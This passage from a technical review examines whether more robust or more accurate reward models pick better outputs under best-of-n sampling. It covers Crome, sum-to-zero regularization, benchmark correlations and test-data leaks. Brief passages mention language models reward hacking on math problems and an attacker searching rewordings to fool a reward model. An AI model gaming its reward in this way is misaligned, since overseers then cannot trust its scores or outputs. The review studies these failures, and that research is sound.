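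### How much the training data limits

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the peak of the curve depends on the number of training pairs. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their small models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the small models on 600 to 300,000 pairs, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

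With $M$ training pairs, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which multiplies by only 1.4 when going from 600 pairs to 300,000. This fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though for the smallest model $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and $K$ is the divergence from the base policy. The gain $\Delta$ then obeys

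$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit involving $K$ holds even for a perfect reward model, because a small departure from the base policy can raise quality only by a limited amount. The limit involving $M$ comes from the number of answers relevant to the prompt. The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, so on average at most $2pM$ are relevant. The best of that many normal draws is unlikely to be much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average. For best-of-n, $K$ is about $\log n - 1$, so increasing $n$ stops helping once $n$ greatly exceeds $pM$.

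The limit applies to any method of training the reward model, including one with a robustness penalty. But the theory assumes that comparisons between some answers give no information about other answers, while a real reward model generalizes across answers. A method can also avoid the limit by adding information that the original pairs lack, as Crome does.

### How Crome trains a reward model

Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds edited and mismatched answers to about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For the edited answers, Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five attributes that should determine an answer's quality, then changes one at a time, improving losing answers and worsening winning ones. These edits produce Crome's "causal" pairs.

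In the "neutral" pairs, which attach two answers to an unrelated question, the reward model should be indifferent. If $\Delta$ is now the difference between the two scores, the loss for a neutral pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The team didn't have to list the superficial features that a reward model might exploit. If the model has learned to favor bullet points, for example, a neutral pair where only one answer has them will push against the habit.

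A filter then removes most pairs that a standard reward model already handles confidently and correctly, leaving a dataset about 3.5 times the size of the original. The team compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs built from answers to other questions. With each method, they trained one kind of reward model that compares two answers directly and another that scores each answer separately.

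| Kind of model | Training method | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | Standard | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21 |
| | RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 18 |
| | Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15 |
| Scores each answer | Standard | 79.1% | 61.5% | 18 |
| | RRM | 83.5% | 65.7% | 18 |
| | Crome | 85.5% | 69.8% | 16 |

Among the models that score each answer separately, Crome beat the standard model by 8.3 points on reworded pairs and by 6.3 points on ordinary ones, so most of its advantage on reworded pairs is general accuracy. Among the models that compare two answers, its advantage on reworded pairs was almost twice its advantage on ordinary ones, so about half of it is extra robustness. The best-of-n experiments used the models that compare two answers.

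### Crome's picks from n = 4 to n = 32

The base policy, Gemma-2-9B-IT, wrote n answers to each RewardBench prompt. The reward models compare two answers at a time, so the team shuffled the candidates, compared the first two, and then compared each winner with the next candidate until none were left. The final pick can depend on the shuffle if the model's preferences are inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 then judged Crome's picks against the standard model's. The last three columns below are calculated from the published results.

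| n | Crome wins | Standard wins | Ties | Crome's win rate without ties | Crome's win rate with ties as half a win | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% | 57% | 50 |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% | 59% | 60 |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% | 60% | 68 |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% | 61% | 81 |

As n grows, the share of prompts that Crome wins rises from 28% to 45%, but the standard model's share also rises. Ties become rarer, presumably because two reward models are less likely to choose the same answer from a larger pool. Among prompts without a tie, Crome wins about two-thirds at every n. If ties count as half a win, Crome's advantage grows slowly.

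The team argues that Crome's gains at large n show robustness to rare flaws, which are more likely to turn up in a large pool. But if such flaws had caused a growing share of the disagreements, Crome's win rate without ties would probably have risen too. Instead it stayed at two-thirds, which is about what noise reduction alone would produce. In the illustration with normal distributions, the reward model with noise $t = 0.5$ wins 68% of the prompts on which it and the $t = 1$ model pick different answers at n = 2. At n = 64, it wins 67% of the time when each model has its own pool.

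The Elo gap also grew 1.6-fold between n = 4 and n = 32, while $d$ grew 2-fold and $d^2$ grew 3.9-fold. The gap's growth looks more like the effect of a higher $\alpha$ than of a lower $\beta$. The comparison is rough because a judge's Elo gap is not a gold score, and n = 32 may be too small for rare flaws to matter much.

More surprisingly, Crome beat RRM by almost exactly the same margins as it beat the standard model, with 28.0% wins to RRM's 14.1% at n = 4 and 45.5% to 22.0% at n = 32. So there is no sign that RRM's picks were better than the standard model's, although RRM ranked 4.7 percentage points more of the reworded pairs correctly. This evidence is indirect because the table doesn't compare RRM with the standard model, and two systems can do equally well against a third without being equally good. Still, RRM may be a case where a reward model became more robust but its picks did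 not improve.

GPT-4 was the only judge in this experiment, and the published description does not mention checking for answer length or swapping the answer order. The judge problems from the previous section therefore apply here too.

### Safety and math

WildGuardTest contains harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and benign ones, which it should answer. The WildGuard classifier labeled the selected responses, so these results do not depend on GPT-4's preferences. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

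| n | Attack success, standard | Attack success, Crome | Gap (points) | Benign prompts refused, standard | Benign prompts refused, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% | 0.6 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 34.6% | 1.5 | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% | 2.1 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 36.7% | 2.6 | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% | 2.7 | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Crome's picks were safer than the standard model's at every n, and the gap grew with n. Crome also refused slightly more benign prompts, but the difference was never more than 0.7 points.

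However, the attack success rate rose with n under every reward model, including Crome. Best-of-2 with the standard reward model gave harmful answers to 32.8% of the harmful prompts, while best-of-32 with Crome did so for 39.4%. On this test, a smaller n improved safety more than a more robust reward model did. This may be because the reward models learned from UltraFeedback to prefer detailed, compliant answers over refusals, which would also explain why refusals of benign prompts became rarer as n grew.

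The math test used GSM8K, grade-school problems with known answers. The team reports that Crome consistently beat both baselines across values of n. This is the most trustworthy of the three measures, since a final number is either right or wrong. But Crome's accuracy on ordinary Reasoning pairs had also risen, from 85.9% to 94.4%, so its better math picks could come from that higher accuracy rather than from robustness.

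Crome was no more accurate than the standard model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, yet it picked better answers under best-of-n sampling. This is evidence against the hypothesis that equal held-out accuracy means equal performance under selection. Some of what Crome learned from the edited answers must have helped it on new text in a way the held-out pairs did not measure.

Existing variants of Crome could separate the two effects more cleanly. One was trained only on the causal pairs, and others added different kinds of neutral pairs, including paraphrases labeled as ties. The variants with neutral pairs did better in the ranking tests. Comparing the variants under best-of-n would show whether training a reward model to ignore superficial differences improves its picks. The published best-of-n results cover only the standard model, RRM and Crome.

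### Keeping scores centered on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use "robustness" to mean accuracy on prompts and answers unlike those in training. They start from how a reward model calculates its score. Before the final layer, the network represents each answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The final layer multiplies it by a fixed list of weights $W$, so

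$$r = \|W\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

where the bars denote length and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of $W$ stays close to 1 during training. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training keeps driving the hidden states of winning and losing answers apart. Hong and colleagues argue that the lengths of the hidden states then vary too much, and the model becomes overconfident on its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

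Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty for each batch of $B$ training pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j\in\{w,l\}} r(x_i,y_{i,j})\right)^2$$

The expression in the large brackets is the average score in the batch. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty's gradient on each answer is proportional to that answer's own score, which would limit extreme scores. By this formula, though, the gradient is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer. Scores of 10 and −10 average to zero, so they incur no penalty. The penalty mostly fixes the additive constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, and that constant doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks. Hong and colleagues did measure a smaller spread of lengths after training with the penalty, but their explanation seems incomplete.

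The other experiments support the account only in part. A loss that pushes the scores even further apart did worse than the standard one in every test, as predicted, but a loss that removes the effect of the scores' overall size did worst.

### Four tests on unfamiliar data

The gold model for these tests was ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Hong and colleagues labeled 51,200 training pairs with it, using answers that 17 language models had written to UltraFeedback prompts. They then tested the reward models in four settings:

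- new answers by the same 17 models to the training prompts
- answers by the same models to new prompts
- answers by four other models to the training prompts
- answers by those four models to new prompts

In the first setting they measured ranking accuracy. In the others, each prompt had four answers, and they measured Kendall's $\tau$, the share of answer pairs that the reward model and the gold model rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. The table shows $\tau$ for the two settings with new prompts.

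| Built on | Training | Same 17 models | Four other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Standard | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.109 |
| | Sum-to-zero | 0.620 | 0.521 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 0.684 | 0.557 | 0.127 |
| | Sum-to-zero | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 0.679 | 0.609 | 0.070 |
| | Sum-to-zero | 0.702 | 0.631 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 0.705 | 0.587 | 0.118 |
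| | Sum-to-zero | 0.720 | 0.611 | 0.110 |

Sum-to-zero training gave a higher $\tau$ for all four networks in all three settings that use it, but the gains are small. The largest, 0.024, equals about 1.2 points of ranking accuracy. The drop when the answers come from unfamiliar models hardly changed. The training slightly improved accuracy on new data in general, with little sign that it made the reward model more robust to answers from unfamiliar models.

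Hong and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard pairs of responses. The responses in a hard pair differ only subtly. They compared it with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the classifier whose accuracy collapsed when Wu and colleagues swapped the math formats. As the penalty got stronger, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, and stayed at about 70% overall. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on hard pairs best predicted how well language models performed after training, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it. If that also holds for best-of-n, the gain on hard pairs is worth the loss on easy ones.

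However, Hong and colleagues used the reward models in these experiments for reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, its gold score kept rising with the sum-to-zero reward model but stalled in the second half of training with the standard one. They tested the 8-billion-parameter reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and the results are adjusted for length. The sum-to-zero version won 9.02% of comparisons and the standard version 8.41%, which they describe as a 7% increase, although the difference is only 0.61 percentage points. Average length changed much more, falling from 2,180 to 1,337.

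These results say little about best-of-n, because the penalty changes the size of the scores, which matters only in reinforcement learning.

### Newer methods

Researchers have since looked for alternatives to ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) is a mixture-of-experts reward model, which combines several specialized parts in one network. The paper also describes ensembles that share most of one network and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the training data instead. It estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would affect the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, chooses weights that should reduce the model's reliance on surface cues, and retrains the model with them. These methods might improve best-of-n outputs, but a lower benchmark loss does not show that they do.

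*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves that its training method prevents "overoptimization", but it uses the word to mean that a reward model's preference probabilities go all the way to 1. Preventing that makes the model less confident but need not change how it ranks answers, so Gao and colleagues' curve could still turn down.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) changes how the language model is trained and keeps the reward model the same. The method steers the language model toward answers where small changes do not alter the score much. It achieved a higher win rate, as judged by a GPT model, than training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also reduced reward hacking on math problems with known answers.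 The method does not carry over to best-of-n, which involves no such training.

One step in their theory does, because it connects sensitivity to wording with accuracy. Suppose the true rewards of two very similar answers differ by at most $g$, but the reward model's scores for them differ by more than $K$, where $K$ is larger than $g$. At least part of that gap must be an error. If such pairs make up a share $P$ of all pairs drawn from the policy, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

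$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(g)\big)^2 P$$

If a fraction $P$ of pairs are paraphrases of equal quality whose scores differ by more than 2, the excess loss is at least $0.29P$, or 0.029 if one pair in ten is like this. A reward model that is sensitive to wording therefore loses accuracy, but only to the extent that near-paraphrases occur among the base policy's own answers. The converse doesn't hold, because scores can be stable in a region and still be wrong there, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge.

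## Comparisons across many reward models

The experiments so far each compared a handful of reward models. Researchers can also measure how well dozens of reward models rank answers on a benchmark, then use each one for best-of-n sampling. This tests whether the models that rank answers better also pick better outputs. With that many models, one lucky training run affects the result much less. But the models differ in many ways, so this design provides weak evidence about why some pick better outputs.

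### Two kinds of correlation

Each reward model contributes two numbers, its benchmark score $x$ and the average quality of its picks $y$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all models. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Because the formula multiplies deviations from the average, one or two extreme models can largely determine the result.

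The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. Let $d$ be the difference between a model's place on the benchmark and its place by quality of picks. For $k$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

If the two rankings of four models differ only by a swap of first and second place, $\sum d^2$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Extreme scores affect $\rho$ less, but swapping two nearly equal models changes it as much as swapping two very different ones.

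### 113 reward models and the same candidate pools

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their base policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which cover math, code, reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and open-ended requests. All 113 reward models scored the same answers, so the results differ only because of which answers they picked.

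The Pearson correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its picks was 0.87, so a straight line accounts for about 76% of the variation in the results. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because Malik and colleagues trained many of the models with only slightly different settings.

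Of the benchmark's parts, accuracy at spotting factual errors correlated most strongly with the quality of the outputs picked. Accuracy on the math questions was a good predictor of results on math and code. The part that tests whether answers stay on topic and the part with several equally correct answers were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven test sets measures those abilities directly.

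Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak base policy. When they tried stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the different test sets stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a base policy whose answers vary a lot in quality. It would probably be weaker for best-of-n with a strong model on fairly easy questions.

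### Reinforcement learning orders the models differently

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a language model to raise its reward model scores. The language model was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below average over different sets of tests, so only scores within the same column are comparable.

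| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3 8B, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu 3 8B, trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu 3 8B, trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

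The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points, but PPO gave nearly the same result with each of them. Above a fairly low threshold, extra accuracy did not help.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers under best-of-16, but they barely improved the language model in PPO. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the weak PPO results. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers who use PPO should copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

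Best-of-n did not have this problem. One likely reason is that it only chooses among answers the base policy already produces, whereas PPO can push the language model toward unfamiliar text that the reward model scores too highly. A benchmark that predicts success in reinforcement learning may not predict success in best-of-n, and vice versa.

### Which benchmarks predict the quality of picks

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of over 18,000 preference pairs, mostly from real user requests, with answers rated by GPT-4. It includes a best-of-n test, in which a reward model gets credit for a prompt only if it ranks the winning answer above every losing one.

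To check the RMB benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick from pools of five answers and measured the picks on four outside tests, including one of safety under attack. RMB's ranking of the reward models had a positive Spearman correlation with the quality of their picks, while RewardBench's ranking correlated poorly. RMB's best-of-n test was generally a better guide than its pairwise test. This makes sense because a reward model passes the best-of-n test only by scoring the best answer highest, and best-of-n sampling uses only the highest-scoring answer.

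However, the correlations were moderate; the axis of the paper's summary chart runs only from −0.3 to 0.6. The check also covered only reward models that output a score directly. RMB's leaderboard has about eight of these, so a few models swapping ranks could change the coefficients a lot.

Some of their pools mixed answers from five small language models. They left out large models because reward models tended to favor one in particular. Malik and colleagues found a related bias, in which reward models rank answers from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. Neither bias matters much in ordinary best-of-n, where one base policy writes the whole pool.

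Zhou and colleagues also ranked the top ten reward models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Among good reward models, those that are better at recognizing helpful answers tend to be worse at recognizing harmless ones, which an average score can hide.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) checked their benchmark, *RM-Bench*, with PPO rather than best-of-n. They used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and measured the resulting language models on math, code and safety. The Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and these measurements was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values correspond to 12 data points, presumably four reward models times three kinds of task. Results from the same reward model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker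 than p = 0.07 implies.

The hard pairs in RM-Bench test a kind of robustness, because the wrong answer has the more attractive style, being longer or better formatted. In a second check, reward models with higher accuracy on these pairs produced language models whose scores fell less when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting. This shows that a reward model's resistance to style can carry over to the language model. But the check again used four reward models and PPO, and it measured dependence on style rather than overall quality.

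Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on several benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be compared directly using the published scores. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each benchmark and the best-of-16 results, with and without the three models trained on reversed labels. The last benchmark contains votes by Chatbot Arena users.

| Benchmark | All 17 models | Without the three reversed-label models |
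|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Every benchmark looks excellent when all 17 models are included, because each benchmark can distinguish a broken reward model from a working one. Developers usually choose among working models, and the benchmarks differ when only those are compared. The 0.87 for 113 models may be partly due to the same effect, since Malik and colleagues chose models with a wide range of scores.

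RM-Bench did better than RewardBench among the 14 working models, possibly because it includes pairs that test resistance to style. Another possible reason is that one language model writes both answers in most RM-Bench pairs, as in a best-of-n candidate pool, whereas RewardBench often pairs answers from different models. With only 14 models, the differences between the coefficients are also uncertain.

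### Cultural knowledge and personal taste

Two later studies repeated the design for narrower kinds of quality. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the everyday knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures, each with one good answer and three bad ones. They then used 20 reward models to pick from pools of 16 answers and measured the picks on three multilingual tests. The quality of the picks had a strong Spearman correlation with the reward models' ranking on CARB, but a weak one with their ranking on M-RewardBench, which is RewardBench translated into other languages. A reward model's accuracy on general questions therefore poorly predicts how well it picks answers that depend on cultural knowledge.

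They also trained language models with 17 reward models, using a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO and the same Tulu starting model as Malik and colleagues. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, and M-RewardBench scores for less than 10%. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, got flat results from their nine decent reward models. The difference may be because the Tulu model had more room to improve on multilingual questions, or because the 17 reward models differed more in quality.

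Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants in *Personalized RewardBench*. They built 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one meets that user's personal criteria. They tested six reward models on these pairs, then used each one to pick from 16 answers by a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger model judged the picks against the same kind of personal criteria.

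| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Place on the benchmark | Average score of picks | Place by picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b | 70.9% | 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.187 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.190 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.190 | 4 |
| internlm2-20b | 65.9% | 5 | 0.179 | 6 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 54.4% | 6 | 0.219 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so $\rho = 1 - 156/210 = 0.26$. For PPO, the coefficient was 0.37. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. Their data don't support this. About a third of random orderings of six models would match the accuracy ranking at least as well as the best-of-n result did, and the least accurate reward model made the second-best picks. They point out that each accuracy figure rests on roughly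 a thousand pairs per domain, which makes each model's score precise, but the correlation still comes from only six models.

Across these studies, reward models with higher ranking accuracy generally pick better outputs, provided that the benchmark tests the same kind of quality as the downstream task. The evidence is strong for general tasks with checkable answers, fair for cultural knowledge, and almost absent for personal taste.

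### Does robustness add anything to accuracy?

Reward models that rank answers more accurately may also be more robust, so robustness could correlate with good picks without causing them. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness do correlate. They edited answers to 300 questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and measured how much the scores of ten reward models changed. One type of edit changed the cultural content, which should affect the score. The other three removed an explicit mention of the culture, translated the answer or rephrased it.

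Among the reward models with the highest CARB accuracy, scores changed a lot when the content changed and little under the other edits. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Raw score changes are hard to compare between reward models because their scores may differ in spread, but a difference in scale would affect all four edits alike, so it can't explain the reversal.

To separate the two properties, researchers could use a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third one explains. Let $r_{RQ}$ be the correlation between robustness and the quality of picks, $r_{AQ}$ the one between accuracy and quality, and $r_{RA}$ the one between robustness and accuracy. Then

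$$r_{RQ\cdot A} = \frac{r_{RQ}-r_{RA}\,r_{AQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RA}^2)(1-r_{AQ}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{AQ}$ is 0.87, as on RewardBench 2, and $r_{RA}$ is 0.7. Accuracy alone would then produce a correlation of 0.61 between robustness and the quality of picks, so the partial correlation would be zero. If the correlation were 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.40, and a study of about 50 reward models would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 113 models that Malik and colleagues tested would be more than enough, if someone also measured how much accuracy each one loses on reworded pairs.

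None of the studies in this section made that calculation. Malik and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did not measure robustness to rewording. Zhang and colleagues measured it but did not examine how it related to picks among equally accurate models. Jeung and colleagues found that stable models picked better robot recordings, but they did not compare models at equal accuracy either.

Ma and colleagues published both measurements for their six reward models. They had a language model paraphrase every answer and tested the reward models again. Skywork-V2-8B and internlm2-20b became more accurate on the paraphrases, by 0.8 and 0.3 points, and the other four lost between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Skywork-V2-8B and internlm2-20b also made the worst picks of the six.

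That would be evidence against robustness if the differences were real, but they are all smaller than the margin of error of about 3 points. The accuracies on the original answers in this test also don't match the main results. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, scores 62.0% in this test and 68.5% in the main results. The comparison of the six models is therefore inconclusive.

### Stronger base models as a common cause

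Even a positive partial correlation would not show that robustness improves the selected outputs, because starting from a stronger language model could make a reward model more accurate, more robust and better at selecting outputs.

Such comparisons can mislead even when they control for accuracy. Suppose accuracy, robustness and the quality of picks each equal the strength of the starting model plus independent noise with a quarter of the variance of that strength. Robustness then has no effect on picks, yet all three pairwise correlations are 0.8, and the correlation between robustness and quality is still 0.44 after controlling for accuracy. This happens because accuracy is only a noisy measure of the starting model's strength, so controlling for it doesn't fully remove the effect of that strength.

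Malik and colleagues' results show that the starting model matters a great deal. They trained reward models on the same combined preference data from different starting points and reported the best result for each:

| Starting model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2% |
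| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3% |

Reward models also kept specific skills from the models they were built on. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at math, beat even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on math questions. The starting model also affected the outputs picked under best-of-16 sampling. With the same data, learning rate and amount of training, the reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT reached 53.8 and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 56.4.

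Zhou and colleagues found something similar for language models that judge answers without special training. The models' accuracy as judges correlated at 0.64 with their rankings as chatbots. Size alone is a poor measure of strength, though. In the personalization study, internlm2-7b made the best picks, while the larger internlm2-20b made the worst.

The amount of training data can act as a common cause in the same way. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained ten reward models from two Llama models and five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. They tested how much each model's internal representation of an answer reveals about qualities such as correctness and harmlessness. The results correlated above 0.8 with the win rates of language models trained against these reward models. But a larger starting model or more data could have raised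 both the test results and the win rates, so the correlations don't show that more informative representations caused the higher win rates.

Of the 14 working models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, 11 started from a version of Tulu 3 8B. Comparing only these closely related models lowers the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results from 0.65 to 0.35 for RewardBench 2, from 0.81 to 0.55 for RM-Bench, and from 0.43 to −0.08 for RewardBench. Part of the drop is expected because the 11 models are more alike. But much of the benchmarks' apparent predictive power came from the three Llama-based models, which had the highest scores on all three benchmarks and in best-of-16 sampling.

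Differences in training data explain some of the remaining mismatch. The two Tulu-based models trained only on the Skywork dataset scored 6 to 8 points higher on RewardBench 2 than four otherwise similar models trained only on Tulu's own preference data. Yet the answers they picked were 1 to 4 points worse. Skywork data mainly helped models spot off-topic or unsafe answers, while Tulu data was better for spotting factual errors, the skill most closely related to good picks on these tests.

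Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes still had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of picks among the 11 Tulu-based models. Ranking accuracy can therefore predict better picks even when the starting models are nearly the same. No one has published the equivalent correlation for robustness to rewording.

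## Whether gains carry over to held-out and adversarial preference data

Wu and colleagues tested their regularized reward model on public prompts, using changes to the text that nobody had tailored to a particular model. Its advantage may not hold on new preference pairs, or on answers that someone has designed to fool it. A gain on one set of preference data can fail to carry over to another for at least four reasons:

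- The test prompts, or quirks in the way the test was put together, were also in the training data.
- The new data require a skill that the old data did not, such as spotting factual errors.
- The new data reword the text in ways that training did not cover.
- Someone searches for answers that fool this particular reward model.

A leak means the gain was smaller than it looked. In the other three cases, the gain may be real but limited. A search is by far the hardest test. In the leap-year pool, a fixed test would reword D once and check whether B still scores higher, while an attacker running a search would reword D thousands of times and keep the highest-scoring version.

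### Leaks and tuning

*RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, listed among its limitations that developers might wrongly train a reward model on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two older benchmarks that supplied some of its prompts. Most such leaks are probably accidental, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they usually happen when developers collect training text from the web. The training dataset UltraFeedback, for example, contains questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Researchers found the overlap by searching for eight-word sequences that appear in both.

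The largest Skywork-Reward model led the RewardBench ranking in October 2024, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some of their training pairs shared prompts with RewardBench, as did other public datasets. When they retrained on cleaned data, the scores rose. Malik and colleagues later ran both versions of the largest model on RewardBench 2, which consists mostly of unpublished prompts. The original scored 75.8% and the cleaned version 75.3%, so this leak seems to have made little difference.

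Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it. If they keep the best-scoring of ten versions of a model, they are partly selecting for the benchmark's quirks. Wu and colleagues note that the best penalty strength varies by transformation and that they settled on $\alpha = 10$ overall, so they probably looked at reWordBench results when choosing it. This may slightly inflate the regularized model's scores, but it can't explain the whole effect, because every penalty strength they tried reduced the accuracy drop on Ignore Above.

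### Unseen prompts with four answers each

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to make this kind of fitting harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. The safety prompts come from an existing collection, and Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties prompts themselves. They compared their prompts with twenty widely used language model tests to make sure none overlapped.

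Outside the Ties part, every prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% it would give with two answers. The last two columns show the scores of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which led the original ranking in October 2024, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper.

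| Part | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | 2024 leader | Highest on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 73.7% | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 40.3% | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 70.5% | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should decline | 94.2% | 96.7% |
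| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| Average | | | 75.8% | 84.1% |

Malik and colleagues mostly avoided labels that depend on taste. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate, and people checked every math and safety example.

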